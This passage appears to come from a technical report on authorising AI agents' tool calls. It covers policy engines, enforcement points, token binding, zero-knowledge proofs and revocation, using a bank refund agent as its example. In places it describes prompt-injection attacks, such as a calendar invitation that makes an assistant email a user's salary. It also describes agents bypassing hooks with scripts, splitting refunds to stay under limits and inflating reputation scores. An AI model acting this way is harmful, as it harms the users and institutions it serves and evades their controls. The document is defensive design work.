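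One argument for allowing some implicit permissions is that writing and maintaining grants takes work. Agents from different organisations could also cooperate more easily if they didn't need a new grant for every harmless request. Strict checking can also lead to too many approval requests, one of the bad habits on NIST's list. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. Claude Code therefore lets its agent read files and edit those inside the current project without review, because reading changes nothing and users can reverse the edits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

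An institution can refuse every implicit permission and still issue many standing permissions that cover whole classes of agents. For example, a company could write down that any agent with a current safety certificate may read its public product data. This permission stays in force between tasks, but it is explicit because the company has recorded it and an auditor can inspect it.

Disagreement remains over reputation scores. An agent whose score rises above a threshold overnight gains access without anyone having considered that agent. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks, and they propose cancelling an agent's tokens when its score falls suddenly. That may be adequate for a shared data feed, but a bank would struggle to explain to an examiner why a score had given an agent access to customers' accounts.

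"Low-stakes" should also be defined by whether the institution can undo an action's consequences. By that definition, reading a patient's file is high-stakes even though it changes nothing in the database, because nobody can make a person forget a diagnosis.

Some actions are too minor to justify a separate grant for each. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents for unwanted side effects, lets an agent mark an email as read without explicit authorisation, but only if it also acts on the message in another way, such as by replying. The test requires authorisation for every change to calendars or support tickets. A company could also allow minor exceptions by writing a short list of permitted side effects, which would make those permissions explicit.

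Official advice leans strict. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies from five countries warned in joint guidance of accountability gaps and of agents gaining excessive privileges. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the partners, summarised its advice as limiting agents to low-risk tasks and enforcing strict privilege controls. Under this advice, even an agent doing low-risk work needs controls on its access.

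### A public price list

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent has to check the price of surgical gloves on a supplier's public website. Under the strict rule, it needs an explicit grant, such as permission to read the public pages of twelve named suppliers until the end of the year, without logging in or submitting forms. Under the tiered approach, it could read the page by default because the hospital has verified the agent as its own. In both cases, the agent can get the price without asking anyone.

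If the agent finds a thirteenth supplier, the strict rule blocks the request or sends it to a person, and the hospital may miss a cheaper offer. The default permission lets the agent read the supplier's page. But the page could contain planted instructions, and an agent that followed them could leak confidential information just by including it in the next web address it requested.

How much this matters depends on what else the agent can access. If it can only look up prices, it has little to leak, and the default is reasonable. If it can also read contracts or patient records, the strict rule is justified even though it means losing the offer. The hospital could record one rule that lets purchasing agents read any public web page, provided they have no access to confidential data. This permission would be explicit and take little more work than a default.

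If the supplier shows negotiated discounts only to customers who log in, the price list is no longer public, and the agent needs permission to log in. Ordering the gloves requires a separate permission.

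## How is a single request allowed or refused?

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent refund card payments of up to 500 dollars, provided the money goes back to the original card within 90 days of the purchase. A customer asks for 480 dollars back, and the model writes a tool call. The request then goes through six steps:

1. **Intercept.** The enforcement point holds the call before the refund function runs and checks that it is complete. An amount without a currency won't do, since 480 pounds is worth more than 500 dollars.
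2. **Collect the facts.** The system looks up what the decision depends on, such as the original card and the purchase date.
3. **Evaluate.** The decision point compares the request and the facts with the bank's policy.
4. **Decide.** The answer is to allow, refuse or escalate.
5. **Execute.** If the answer is to allow, the enforcement point passes on the call with exactly the values it checked.
6. **Record.** The system logs the request, the decision, the rule behind it and the outcome.

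*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that an authorization decision may end up depending on facts supplied by the model it is supposed to control. If the refund agent reports the purchase date, a planted instruction can make a two-year-old purchase look recent. The bank should take the date and the original card from its own payment records. The agent only needs to state which payment to refund, how much, and to which card.

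The log should record refused requests as well as approved ones. *Authorization Architectures* also recommends recording the instruction that started the task and the material that influenced the request, with sensitive fields redacted. Without these records, an investigator could see that the agent requested a refund to a stranger's card but not that an email prompted the request.

### The decision rule

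A policy can contain permissions and prohibitions. When the decision point tests one of them against a request, the result is true if it applies and false if it doesn't. The result can also be an error, for example because a fact is missing. If P is the set of permissions, F the set of prohibitions and q the request, a strict rule is:

> allow(q) ⇔ (∃p ∈ P : p(q) = true) ∧ (∀f ∈ F : f(q) = false)

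The system allows a request only if at least one permission applies and every prohibition evaluates to false. If no permission applies, it refuses the request, a rule called default deny. If a prohibition applies, it refuses no matter how many permissions apply. It also refuses if checking a prohibition produces an error, for example because a fact is missing, since the prohibition might have applied.

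Errors in permissions are less dangerous, because a permission that produces an error doesn't count as true. The system then refuses the request unless another permission fully covers it.

The formula works only if the decision point responds. If it is down or takes too long, the enforcement point has to refuse the request on its own, which engineers call failing closed.

### How Cedar and XACML handle errors

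Cedar is an open-source policy language that Amazon developed. A Cedar request has four parts: the principal, the action, the resource and the context, which holds any other facts. The bank's rules might look like this, with the payment as the resource and the amount in cents:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.currency == "USD" &&
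  context.amount <= 50000 &&
  context.card == resource.originalCard &&
  context.daysSincePurchase <= 90
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.refundsSuspended };
```

The second rule lets the bank stop all refunds during a fraud investigation. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes how Amazon applies the Cedar language to agents on its Bedrock AgentCore platform. Conditions there can test the values in a tool call and the details of the agent's OAuth token.

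Cedar refuses requests by default, and its prohibitions override its permissions. But it skips any rule that produces an error, which changes f(q) = false to f(q) ≠ true in the formula. Suppose the fraud system crashes and the value of "refundsSuspended" is missing. The prohibition that checks this value produces an error, so Cedar skips it and the permission allows the refund, possibly during a fraud investigation.

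Cedar's designers chose this deliberately because they worried that an application working well with 100 rules might start refusing every request after somebody added a faulty 101st. That concern is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but a bank would usually rather delay refunds than pay them during a suspected fraud. The source code of Cedar 4.11.0 contains no other way of handling errors, but Cedar reports them alongside each decision. The bank's enforcement point can therefore read the report and refuse the request if a prohibition failed. The bank could also add "refundsSuspended == false" to the conditions of the permission, so that a missing value would make the permission fail.

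XACML, an older policy language from the standards body OASIS, has four possible answers to a request: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) and Indeterminate (the decision point could not evaluate the request). An administrator also picks a combining algorithm, which determines the result when rules disagree. Under the "deny-overrides" algorithm, one Deny overrides any number of Permits. The result also depends on what a faulty rule could have returned. If one rule permits a refund and a faulty rule might have denied it, the result is Indeterminate, but if the faulty rule could only have permitted it, the result is Permit.

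The enforcement point determines what happens after an Indeterminate result. A "deny-biased" enforcement point refuses everything except a Permit, while a "permit-biased" one allows everything except a Deny. Combining deny-overrides with a deny-biased enforcement point gives the strict rule in the formula. It also avoids some of the disruption that worried Cedar's designers, because a broken permission cannot block requests that other permissions cover.

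Two details of XACML can undo this protection. First, XACML by default treats a missing fact as an empty list rather than an error, so a rule that looks for a match finds none. A prohibition on refunds to customers marked "under investigation" would then not apply if the mark failed to load. The policy's author has to set an option called MustBePresent to get an error instead. Second, the algorithm called "deny-unless-permit" refuses a request when no rule permits it, but a single Permit overrides every Deny. If a bank chose this algorithm, its fraud suspension would have no effect.

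OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0*, a February 2026 draft, extends XACML's model to formats other than XML. It keeps these combining algorithms, so policy writers will still have to choose between them.

### The Open Agent Passport

Cedar and XACML work for any kind of software. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a system specifically for agents. Uchibeke founded the company that develops it, but the specification is open and anyone can build their own version.

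The passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, its capabilities (the kinds of action it may take) and its limits, such as a maximum amount per transaction. It also has an assurance level, which reflects how thoroughly someone has verified the agent's details, from a self-declaration up to checks of government identity or financial documents. For each capability there is a policy pack, a short list of conditions that lead to refusal. When the agent makes a tool call, the system works through these steps and stops at the first one that gives an answer:

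1. If the passport is not active, refuse.
2. If the passport does not list the capability that the call needs, refuse.
3. If there is no policy pack for that capability, refuse.
4. If the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum, refuse.
5. If any refusal condition in the pack is true, refuse.
6. If the passport's limits say that approval is required, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

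The passport contains all the permissions and the packs contain only reasons to refuse, so a prohibition always overrides a permission. The conditions can compare numbers and check whether a value is on a list, but they cannot loop or consult outside systems, which keeps the decisions deterministic. Every decision comes with a signed log entry.

The published steps do not cover cases where a condition cannot be tested because a value is missing. In a public contest that Uchibeke's company ran, the software refused such calls and gave "evaluation error" as the reason. It also refuses calls when the authorisation service is unavailable. An operator can switch this off during development or migration, and the log records the change.

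When Uchibeke published the paper in March 2026, the company's software did not yet carry out step 6, escalation, and organisations that wanted a person's approval had to build it into their own applications. The approval setting belongs to the passport, so as written it would hold for approval every refund that the agent could otherwise make, including one for 5 dollars. A refund over the limit would never reach a person, because step 5 refuses it first.

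Cedar and XACML have no "escalate" answer either. A bank can get the same effect with a second permission that covers refunds of up to 1,000 dollars if a manager's approval is attached. When the ordinary permission doesn't allow a refund, the enforcement point checks whether it would be allowed with approval and, if so, asks a manager. *Authorization Architectures* argues that "allow this action?" is a poor question on its own, because the person can't tell what they are agreeing to. The approval request should show the action, its values and the material that led to it, and let the person approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it.

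### Five requests to the refund agent

Under the bank's policy, with no suspension in force and no second permission for larger amounts, the strict rule gives these results:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund 480 dollars to the original card, 30 days after the purchase | Allow | The permission covers the amount, card and date. |
| Refund 520 dollars to the original card | Refuse | The amount is over the limit. |
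| Refund 480 dollars to a different card | Refuse | The permission covers only the original card. |
| Delete a customer's record | Refuse | No permission mentions deletion. |
| Refund 480 dollars to the original card while the policy service is down | Refuse | The enforcement point has no decision to carry out. |

An agent could split the 520-dollar refund into two refunds of 260 dollars, and checking each request separately would allow both.

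The sample refund pack in Uchibeke's paper checks the amount, currency and reason for a refund, but not which card receives it or how old the purchase is. With that pack alone, the Open Agent Passport would allow a 480-dollar refund to a thief's card. The bank would have to add conditions for the card and the age of the purchase. Conditions cannot consult outside systems, so the bank's own software would also have to look up the original card and purchase date and attach them to the call before the check.

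A bank that fails closed refuses even valid refunds when the policy service is down. Running a second copy of the service makes this less likely. The bank should also tell the agent what went wrong, because Yang and colleagues found that models often switched to more powerful tools after a fault. An agent that has been told the service is down can instead ask the customer to try again later. Uchibeke's refusals include a reason code and a plain explanation for this reason. Explanations can also help an attacker, since "over the 500-dollar limit" reveals what to change, and XACML allows the decision point to withhold such details.

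### Where the check can sit

*Authorization Architectures* compares six places to put an enforcement point. It finds that a check closer to the resource is harder to bypass than one closer to the model, but has less information about the task and why the agent is making the request. The table below summarizes that comparison and adds a proxy that holds credentials.

| Place | Information available | How a request could get round it |
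|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, the software that runs the model and its tools | The user's task, earlier steps, the proposed tool and its values | The agent runs a script that contacts the service directly, or an attacker takes over the framework. |
| Gateway between agents and tools | The tool, its values and the agent's token | A program with its own credential and network connection contacts the tool directly. |
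| Credential-holding proxy | The agent's identity and each request that needs the credential | The agent finds another working credential. |
| The tool's own server | The exact operation and the current state of the record, but often only the credential's owner and not the user or task | Someone reaches the same data another way, such as through a direct database connection. |
| Network filter | The program making the connection and its destination | The agent misuses a service that the filter allows. |

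The Open Agent Passport runs in the agent framework. Its check, called a hook, runs before each tool call, and the tool cannot run until the hook returns a decision. The hook is ordinary code outside the model, so a prompt injection does not affect it. But this protection depends on the framework using the hook every time, and Uchibeke acknowledges that the algorithm cannot prove this. NVIDIA's security guidance, which the paper cites, warns that an application cannot monitor what happens after it hands control to another program. If the refund agent can run scripts, one approved command could contain a refund request that the hook never inspects.

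*Authorization Architectures* illustrates the trade-off with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarise the week's meetings, but one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then send the email.

A check in the framework can refuse both actions if it tracks where text came from, because neither action is part of summarising meetings and both were prompted by an untrusted invitation. A check attached to the email tool has only the message and its outside recipient, so it cannot distinguish this email from one the user wanted. A gateway in front of the email service has the same problem. The agent's token is valid, so the gateway must either block all outside email or let this one through. However, if a helper agent sends the email without going through the framework, only the gateway can still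 stop it.

The paper therefore recommends layered checks. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, likewise recommends enforcing permissions at every hop between agents and again at the final tool, API or data system. A check at the gateway alone could miss a confused deputy later in the chain.

If the bank could run only one check on its refund agent, the best place for it would be the refund server. That server already has the payment records needed to enforce the limits on amount, card and date, and every refund must pass through it, whichever agent or script sent the request. A check at the email server would be much less useful for the calendar assistant, because whether an email is acceptable depends on what the user asked for.

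### Why the model should never hold the credential

A model can repeat anything in the text it works from. If that text includes a password or access key, a planted instruction can get the model to put it in an email or a web address. It may also end up in logs and in the agent's notes. Anyone who obtains it can contact the service directly, bypassing the framework, gateway or proxy that was supposed to check each request. The agent can also do this without any attacker, by writing a script that uses the password or key.

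A proxy can hold the key to a service so that the key never reaches the model. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy checks the request, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the result.

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, describe a similar arrangement in their company's open-source platform for running agents. The agent and each of its tool servers run in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and processes. The platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server's and never the agent's. Each agent receives its own cryptographic identity when it starts, and the network lets it reach only the services that the policy lists. The paper doesn't report any attacks against this design. Benkovich and Valkov say they haven't yet added strict spending limits.

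Hiding the key from the agent prevents theft but not misuse. If a proxy adds the bank's key to every request the agent sends, a 5,000-dollar refund will go through just as a 480-dollar one would. Hardy's compiler misused its licence in the same way. The proxy must also apply the policy, or pass the request to something that does. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that gateways accept the agent's credential, apply the policy and pass on only a narrower credential for acting on the user's behalf. If the next service leaks that credential, a thief can do less with it than with the original.

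### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Uchibeke uses two examples to show why it is not a substitute for checking permissions.

In the first case, a prompt injection leads an agent to try to read a system file that lists a computer's user accounts. The permission check blocks the request because the file is not among those the agent may read. A sandbox alone would also be enough to stop it.

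An agent with a limit of 100 dollars per transaction might try to charge 500. A sandbox alone would let the charge through, because it allows connections to the payment service, which the agent needs for its work. A permission check would compare the amount with the limit and refuse the charge.

Conversely, an agent might have permission to run a data-analysis program that turns out to contain malicious code. The permission check approves the call because the call itself is in order, and only the sandbox limits the damage the code can do. Uchibeke therefore recommends using both a permission check and a sandbox for agents that handle money, data or code.

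They are not always clearly distinct. Uchibeke also describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use web browsers, which translates web requests into meaningful actions and refuses any that its policy doesn't permit. The refund agent needs a check that can compare the amount, card and date with the bank's limits, whatever the product is called.

### How long a check takes

Uchibeke measured the Open Agent Passport's delay with 1,000 requests in each configuration. When the company's cloud service made the decision, the median delay was 53 milliseconds and 99 per cent took less than about 77 milliseconds, excluding travel time between the customer's computer and the service. When the local machine made the decision, the median was 174 milliseconds and 99 per cent took less than 358 milliseconds. Local checks were slower because each one started a separate Python process, so a better-engineered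 version could probably reduce the delay considerably.

Comparing the request with the policy took only about 15 of the 53 milliseconds. Looking up the passport took about 20, signing the decision about 10, and handling the web request most of the rest. The service saves its log entry after returning the decision, which avoids another 9 milliseconds of delay. But if the service crashed before saving the entry, a refund could go ahead without being logged, so a bank might prefer to wait the extra 9 milliseconds.

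These measurements come from a company testing its own product with about 1,000 simultaneous checks. Uchibeke says large organisations may need more than 10,000 checks a second, a rate the company had not tested.

Tools typically take between 200 milliseconds and several seconds to run, so a customer waiting for one refund would hardly notice the check. For an agent that makes 100 tool calls in a row, the checks would add about 17 seconds if run locally, or 5.3 seconds plus network time if run in the cloud.

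Delays like these tempt developers to skip checks on minor calls, reuse old decisions or approve calls in batches. *Authorization Architectures* warns that attackers can exploit each shortcut. It suggests a quick check for calls known to be safe and a full check for new or risky ones. The component that sorts the calls then becomes a target. An attacker could flood the system with borderline requests until it has no capacity for full checks, and a system that fails closed would then refuse legitimate refunds too.

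## How is a permission tied cryptographically to one agent and one action?

When a bank's decision point allows a $480 refund, the refund server needs evidence of that decision. The simplest evidence is a bearer token, but anyone who steals the token can use it, and it usually covers a general kind of action, such as "make refunds", rather than one particular refund.

Tokens often leak in unexpected ways. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, give the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. Even without a leak, a client has to show its token to every server it uses, and a dishonest server could present it elsewhere. The more details of its intended use a permission is bound to, the less a thief can do with a copy.

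### The agent's key

Tying a permission to one agent usually starts with a key pair. The token contains a hash of the agent's public key, and the server accepts the token only from a sender that proves it holds the matching private key. A thief who copies only the token can't use it.

Mutual TLS ties a permission to one agent through the connection itself. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, only the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client does too. RFC 8705, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), specifies how to tie an OAuth token to the client's certificate.

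DPoP, an IETF standard since September 2023, is for cases where client certificates are unavailable or awkward. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. When the software asks for a token, the authorisation server ties the token to the public key.
3. For each request, the software signs a new proof that contains the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token.
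4. The receiving server checks the signature and compares these details with the request.

The private key belongs in ordinary software outside the model, like any other credential.

A DPoP proof does not cover the body of the request, where the amount of a refund would normally be. Fett and colleagues left the body out to keep the method simple, and they rely on TLS to protect it. But TLS protects only a single connection. If the request passes through a gateway that decrypts it, someone who controls the gateway could change the refund from 480 to 4,800 and the DPoP proof would still be valid.

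Binding a token to a key also does not stop an agent from misusing its own key. An attacker who can run code inside the client can have it sign new proofs, even if the key is locked in hardware. A prompt injection can have the same effect without running any code, because the agent's software will sign whatever request the injection causes the model to make.

A bank employee could also misuse the key by creating DPoP proofs with future dates on a bank computer, then copying them to another machine and using them later, avoiding the bank's audit controls. To prevent this, a server can require each proof to include a recent nonce, an unpredictable value that the server supplies.

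### What a SPIFFE identity proves

SPIFFE, an open standard from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, gives identities to running programs. A refund agent's identity might be "spiffe://bank.example/agents/refund". A local service checks details of the running program, such as which machine and container it runs in, and issues a short-lived identity document if they match the registered description.

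A valid document proves that the identity service recently recognised this program. It doesn't necessarily prove which model the program uses, and it doesn't show what instructions the model has or whether planted text has influenced it. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an attacker could replace an approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. For high-risk agents, it recommends signing a list of the approved code and model versions and checking, when the agent runs, that the loaded software matches the list.

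Even with that check, the document identifies the agent but doesn't authorise a refund. It can be a certificate, which works with mutual TLS, or a bearer token, which anyone who stole a copy could use.

### A described action

An ordinary OAuth token has a scope, which is a list of short labels such as "refunds:write". Rich Authorization Requests, an IETF standard since 2023, allows a structured description instead. For the refund it might look like this:

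```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "card_refund",
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "payment": "7731",
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}]
```

A server that checks this description will not accept the token for a supplier payment or a larger refund. But the standard leaves each service to define its own fields, and the server must compare them with the request. If the server checks only that the token is genuine, the description has no effect.

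*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to obtain such a token when an action needs approval. Suppose the bank requires a manager's consent for refunds over 500 dollars. When the agent requests one, the refund server replies with a signed description of the refund, called a challenge. The agent passes the challenge unchanged to the client application, which sends it to an authorisation server. That server asks the manager and, if the manager agrees, issues a token for the described refund only. The authorisation server may narrow the description but not broaden it.

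The refund server wrote and signed the description, so the manager does not have to trust the agent's account of the request. An agent that has read a fraudulent email might describe a payment to a thief as a routine refund. In the proposal's example, the challenge for a payment of 5,000 pounds to a named company lasts five minutes and the resulting token lasts two. When the stakes are high, the proposal also recommends binding the token to a key and accepting it only once. The proposal is an early draft by individual contributors and expires on 27 December 2026 unless they renew it.

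Banks' payment codes and the mandates used in automated purchasing apply the same idea to an amount and a payee.

### A transaction

A refund request may pass through several of the bank's internal services before any money moves. A compromised service could change the amount before passing the request on. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) addresses this with a signed token that accompanies the request inside the organisation.

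The service that first receives the request exchanges the agent's access token for a transaction token. The new token contains a transaction number, the principal the request is made for, its purpose, and details that must not change as the request passes between services. In the draft's example, these details are an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, and the token expires after six minutes. Each service checks the token's signature and forwards it unchanged. A compromised service can still alter the request sent alongside the token, but a later service that takes the amount from the token will use the correct one.

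Transaction tokens are still vulnerable to replay, in which someone presents a valid token again. A service can prevent this by storing each transaction number until the token expires and refusing repeats. A transaction token also does not identify whoever presents it, so services have to authenticate each other separately. In *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, Raut (2026) proposes adding two fields, one for the acting agent and one for the person or system that set it to work. These fields would make the record clearer but would not prove that the sender is the named agent.

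The Transaction Tokens draft is further along than the other two but is not yet a standard. It belongs to the IETF's OAuth working group rather than to individual contributors, and the July 2026 version is valid until 31 January 2027. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, NIST named Transaction Tokens, DPoP and Rich Authorization Requests as useful building blocks in an August post on agents, but added that adopting standards does not by itself make an agent safe.

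### The exact request

The strictest binding covers every value in the tool call. The decision point hashes the call and signs the hash. The refund server then hashes the call it receives and compares the two hashes, which differ if even one digit has changed.

Both sides must write the request the same way, called a canonical form, before hashing it. Otherwise one program might write 480 and another 480.00, and the server would refuse a valid refund. A careless format can also make two different requests look identical. Suppose the bank joins the payment number to the amount. A refund of 480 dollars on payment 7731 becomes "7731480", but so does a refund of 31,480 dollars on payment 77. A permission for the small refund would then also cover the large one. Named fields in a fixed order, with amounts in cents, avoid both problems.

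HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard from 2024, can sign a hash of a request's body. The hash covers the exact bytes sent, so an intermediary that only reformats the body would break the signature. This is safe but can be inconvenient when a call passes through several systems.

The decision point can add three more bindings to the signed permission:

- **The policy version.** If the bank lowers its refund limit to 200 dollars, the server can refuse a permission issued under the old limit.
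- **An expiry time.** A permission that someone finds in a log the next day no longer works.
- **A single-use number.** The server records the number when it makes the refund and refuses any later request that uses it.

### What happens to the 480-dollar refund

Under the bank's refund policy, the decision point might sign this permission at 10:00:

```
agent key:       hash of the refund agent's public key
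request:         hash of {refund, payment 7731, 48000 cents, USD, original card}
policy version:  refunds-12
issued:          10:00:00
expires:         10:02:00
single-use no.:  a long random number
```

The refund agent's software then sends the tool call with the permission and a signature made with the agent's own key. If nothing has changed, the server pays the refund. Four kinds of misuse fail:

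| Misuse | Why the server refuses |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the amount to 4,800 dollars. | The hash of the request no longer matches the hash in the permission. |
| A purchasing agent presents the permission. | It cannot produce a signature with the refund agent's key. |
| The refund agent uses the permission again at 10:01. | The server has already recorded the single-use number. |
| The refund agent first presents it at 10:05. | The permission expired at 10:02. |

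If an attacker also replaces the hash in the permission, the decision point's signature becomes invalid. If the agent instead asks the decision point for a new permission for 4,800 dollars, the request fails without any cryptography because the amount is over the bank's limit.

Preventing a second use is the hardest of these checks to run reliably. If the bank has two refund servers with separate lists of used numbers, an agent could present the same permission to both at once and receive two refunds. The servers need a shared list, which both Fett and colleagues and Tulshibagwale and colleagues say is not always feasible. The server must also record the number and the payment together, so that a crash cannot leave one without the other. If the agent never receives the reply and tries again, the server should return the result of the original refund instead of paying twice. The server can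 delete the number once the permission has expired, so a short lifetime keeps the list short.

### A valid permission for a bad refund

Suppose a customer keeps a coat and sends the shop a forged return receipt. The agent accepts the receipt as genuine and requests a 480-dollar refund to the original card, 30 days after the purchase. The request is within the bank's policy, so the decision point signs a permission, and every check in the table passes.

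The signature shows that the decision point approved this exact request, but it cannot show that the receipt was genuine or that the agent had a good reason to ask. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández similarly distinguish a commitment to a request from the agent's internal intent.

A signature also cannot show that the permission was wise. If an administrator sets the limit at 50,000 dollars by mistake, the decision point will sign refunds up to that amount. Before anything is signed, the bank can reduce both risks by checking returns against its own warehouse records and having a second person review changes to the policy.

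### Proving that a request satisfies a policy

In the refund example, the server trusts the decision point's word that the request satisfied the policy. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose having the agent prove it instead. They define a relation between a public statement x, which the checking gateway can see, and a private witness w, which only the prover knows:

> x = (id, h_q, h_c, pid, n, t)
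>
> w = (sk, ρ, attrs, q, c)

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| id | The agent's public identifier |
| h_q and h_c | Hashes of the request and of its context |
| pid | An identifier for one version of the policy |
| n and t | A nonce and a time |
| sk and ρ | The agent's secret key and a random number, from which it computes its identifier |
| attrs | Private facts that the policy depends on, such as the agent's refund limit |
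| q and c | The request and its context in full |

Context means the conditions surrounding the request, such as whether the bank has suspended refunds. The relation holds only if four conditions are all true:

1. **The agent is the right one.** The secret key and random number produce the public identifier. Without this condition, another agent could use the proof.
2. **The request is the right one.** The private request produces the hash h_q. Without this, a proof for a small refund could authorise a large one.
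3. **The context is the right one.** The private context produces the hash h_c. Without this, a proof made under normal conditions could pass during a fraud investigation.
4. **The policy allows it.** The policy that pid identifies returns "yes" for these private facts, this request and this context.

The agent then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The gateway can verify that some witness satisfies all four conditions without seeing the witness. The proof fails if the identifier, request hash or policy version in the public statement is changed, so this check also rejects the altered amount and the borrowed permission.

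A proof cannot tell whether someone has used it before. The gateway therefore keeps a set N of used nonces and accepts a request only if the proof is valid and this condition holds:

> n ∉ N and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

The nonce must be new and the time must fall within the gateway's window. Both values are part of the proven statement, so a thief can't reuse an old proof by attaching a new nonce to it.

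### When is zero knowledge worth having?

The main gain is privacy. A hospital's agent might prove to an outside laboratory's gateway that a patient's record meets the conditions for ordering a test, without revealing the record. A bank that runs both its decision point and its refund server gains much less, because it already holds the facts, and an ordinary signature is simpler and faster.

The privacy is limited because whoever carries out the refund must learn the amount and the card, even if the gateway does not. The request hash in the formal model also contains no random value, so an observer who can list all the plausible refunds could hash each one and see which matches.

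As written, the relation's four conditions also don't require anyone other than the agent to vouch for the private facts. If the policy checks only whether the agent's limit is at least 480 dollars, a dishonest agent can claim a limit of 10,000. The policy would also need to check the bank's signature on the limit. Letting the model supply the purchase date creates the same problem, but a zero-knowledge proof makes it worse because the gateway can't see the false value.

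Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call their security properties "candidate" and leave full proofs for later. They sketch why an attacker who violated any of these properties would have to break a standard cryptographic assumption or, for replay, defeat the gateway's checks.

### What the prototype does

The two researchers also built a working prototype that covers only part of the relation. It proves that the agent knows the secret behind its identifier and that private facts satisfy a fixed policy. It attaches these claims to a hash of the agent's plan, and the gateway checks the nonce and time.

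An earlier version computed the agent's identifier from its secret alone. The current version adds a random number so that an observer can't test guesses at the secret by hashing them. One passage of the paper still describes the old method. The new method relies on a different assumption from the identifier in the formal model, so the paper's security argument for that identifier does not apply to the new one.

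The prototype does not bind the proof to a context. If the bank suspended refunds a few seconds after the agent made a proof, the proof would not show the change. The prototype also has no field for the policy version. The policy is part of the circuit, the set of equations that the proof system checks, so a change to the rules requires a new circuit. No independent auditor has reviewed the circuit.

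The circuit has only 531 constraints, or equations, while computing the SHA-256 hash that the prototype uses normally takes tens of thousands, so the prototype probably computes the hash outside the proof. If so, the proof alone would not establish that the facts checked against the policy came from the plan with that hash, and the gateway would have to check this separately.

On a desktop computer, preparing the private inputs took an average of 62 milliseconds, producing the proof 352 and checking it 309. These times include starting a new program for each step, so better engineering should reduce them. At these speeds, a separate proof for each of 100 tool calls would add about 72 seconds. An agent could instead prove a whole plan once, but then something else has to ensure that it keeps to the plan.

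### From the authorised request to the executed one

A valid proof or signature concerns the request that the gateway checked. It does not guarantee that the same request runs afterwards. The paper expresses this gap as follows:

> VerifyAuth(pp, x, π) = 1 ⇏ q_exec = q_auth

The left side means that the proof π is valid for the statement x, where pp is the proof system's public settings. The right side means that the executed request is the same as the authorised one. A bug or an intrusion could cause a gateway to approve a refund of 480 dollars but then pass 4,800 to the payment system.

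The conditions can also change while the request stays the same. If the gateway checks a refund at 10:00:00 and the payment runs at 10:00:30, the bank may have suspended refunds in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Including the context in the proof would not solve it, because the proof would only show the context at the time of the check.

The bank can narrow both gaps by having the refund server verify the permission itself immediately before it pays, using the same values for the check and the payment. He and Yu allow an approval to require that certain conditions be checked again at execution. For a refund, that could mean looking up the fraud suspension again.

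These measures still depend on the refund server behaving correctly. As evidence that it does, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest protected hardware, signed receipts for completed actions, or remote attestation, in which a computer proves what software it is running. They leave open how to combine such evidence with their authorisation proof.

### Expiry and revocation

A permission that lasts two minutes usually expires before anyone notices a problem with it. Revocation matters more for permissions that last hours and for the credentials an agent uses to obtain new permissions.

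RFC 7009, an IETF standard from 2013, lets a client ask an authorisation server to cancel a token. But a refund server that checks only the signature and expiry time will still accept a cancelled token. To detect cancellations, it must either ask the authorisation server about each token, which takes time, or receive notices of cancelled ones. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a central revocation service that sends such notices in near real time. It also recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegated permissions.

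To cancel only the 480-dollar refund, the bank can send that permission's single-use number to the refund server, which then treats the number as already used. The agent's other permissions continue to work. To stop the agent altogether, the bank has to revoke the agent's key and prevent the agent from obtaining new permissions. Neither step recovers money the server has already sent.

Exchanging one token for another can delay the effect of revocation. A transaction token may outlast the access token that the first service exchanged for it, if the organisation's policy allows this. The service that issues transaction tokens may check whether the access token has been revoked, but the draft does not require this check. A bank that wants revocation to take effect quickly should require it and give transaction tokens short lifetimes.

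An organisation may also have to replace an algorithm. DPoP proofs name their signature algorithm, so the organisation can switch to another that its software supports. But the standard uses only SHA-256 for its hashes, so replacing it would require a short new specification.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. An organisation that turns out to use one of them could switch to another without redesigning its permissions if its system allows algorithms to be replaced, and could stop accepting the old signatures within minutes if its permissions are short-lived.

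### Records that nobody can alter unnoticed

Decision records have to last much longer than permissions, because an auditor may ask about a refund years later. A common method is to chain the records by including in each one a hash of the record before it:

> rᵢ = (dᵢ, H(rᵢ₋₁))

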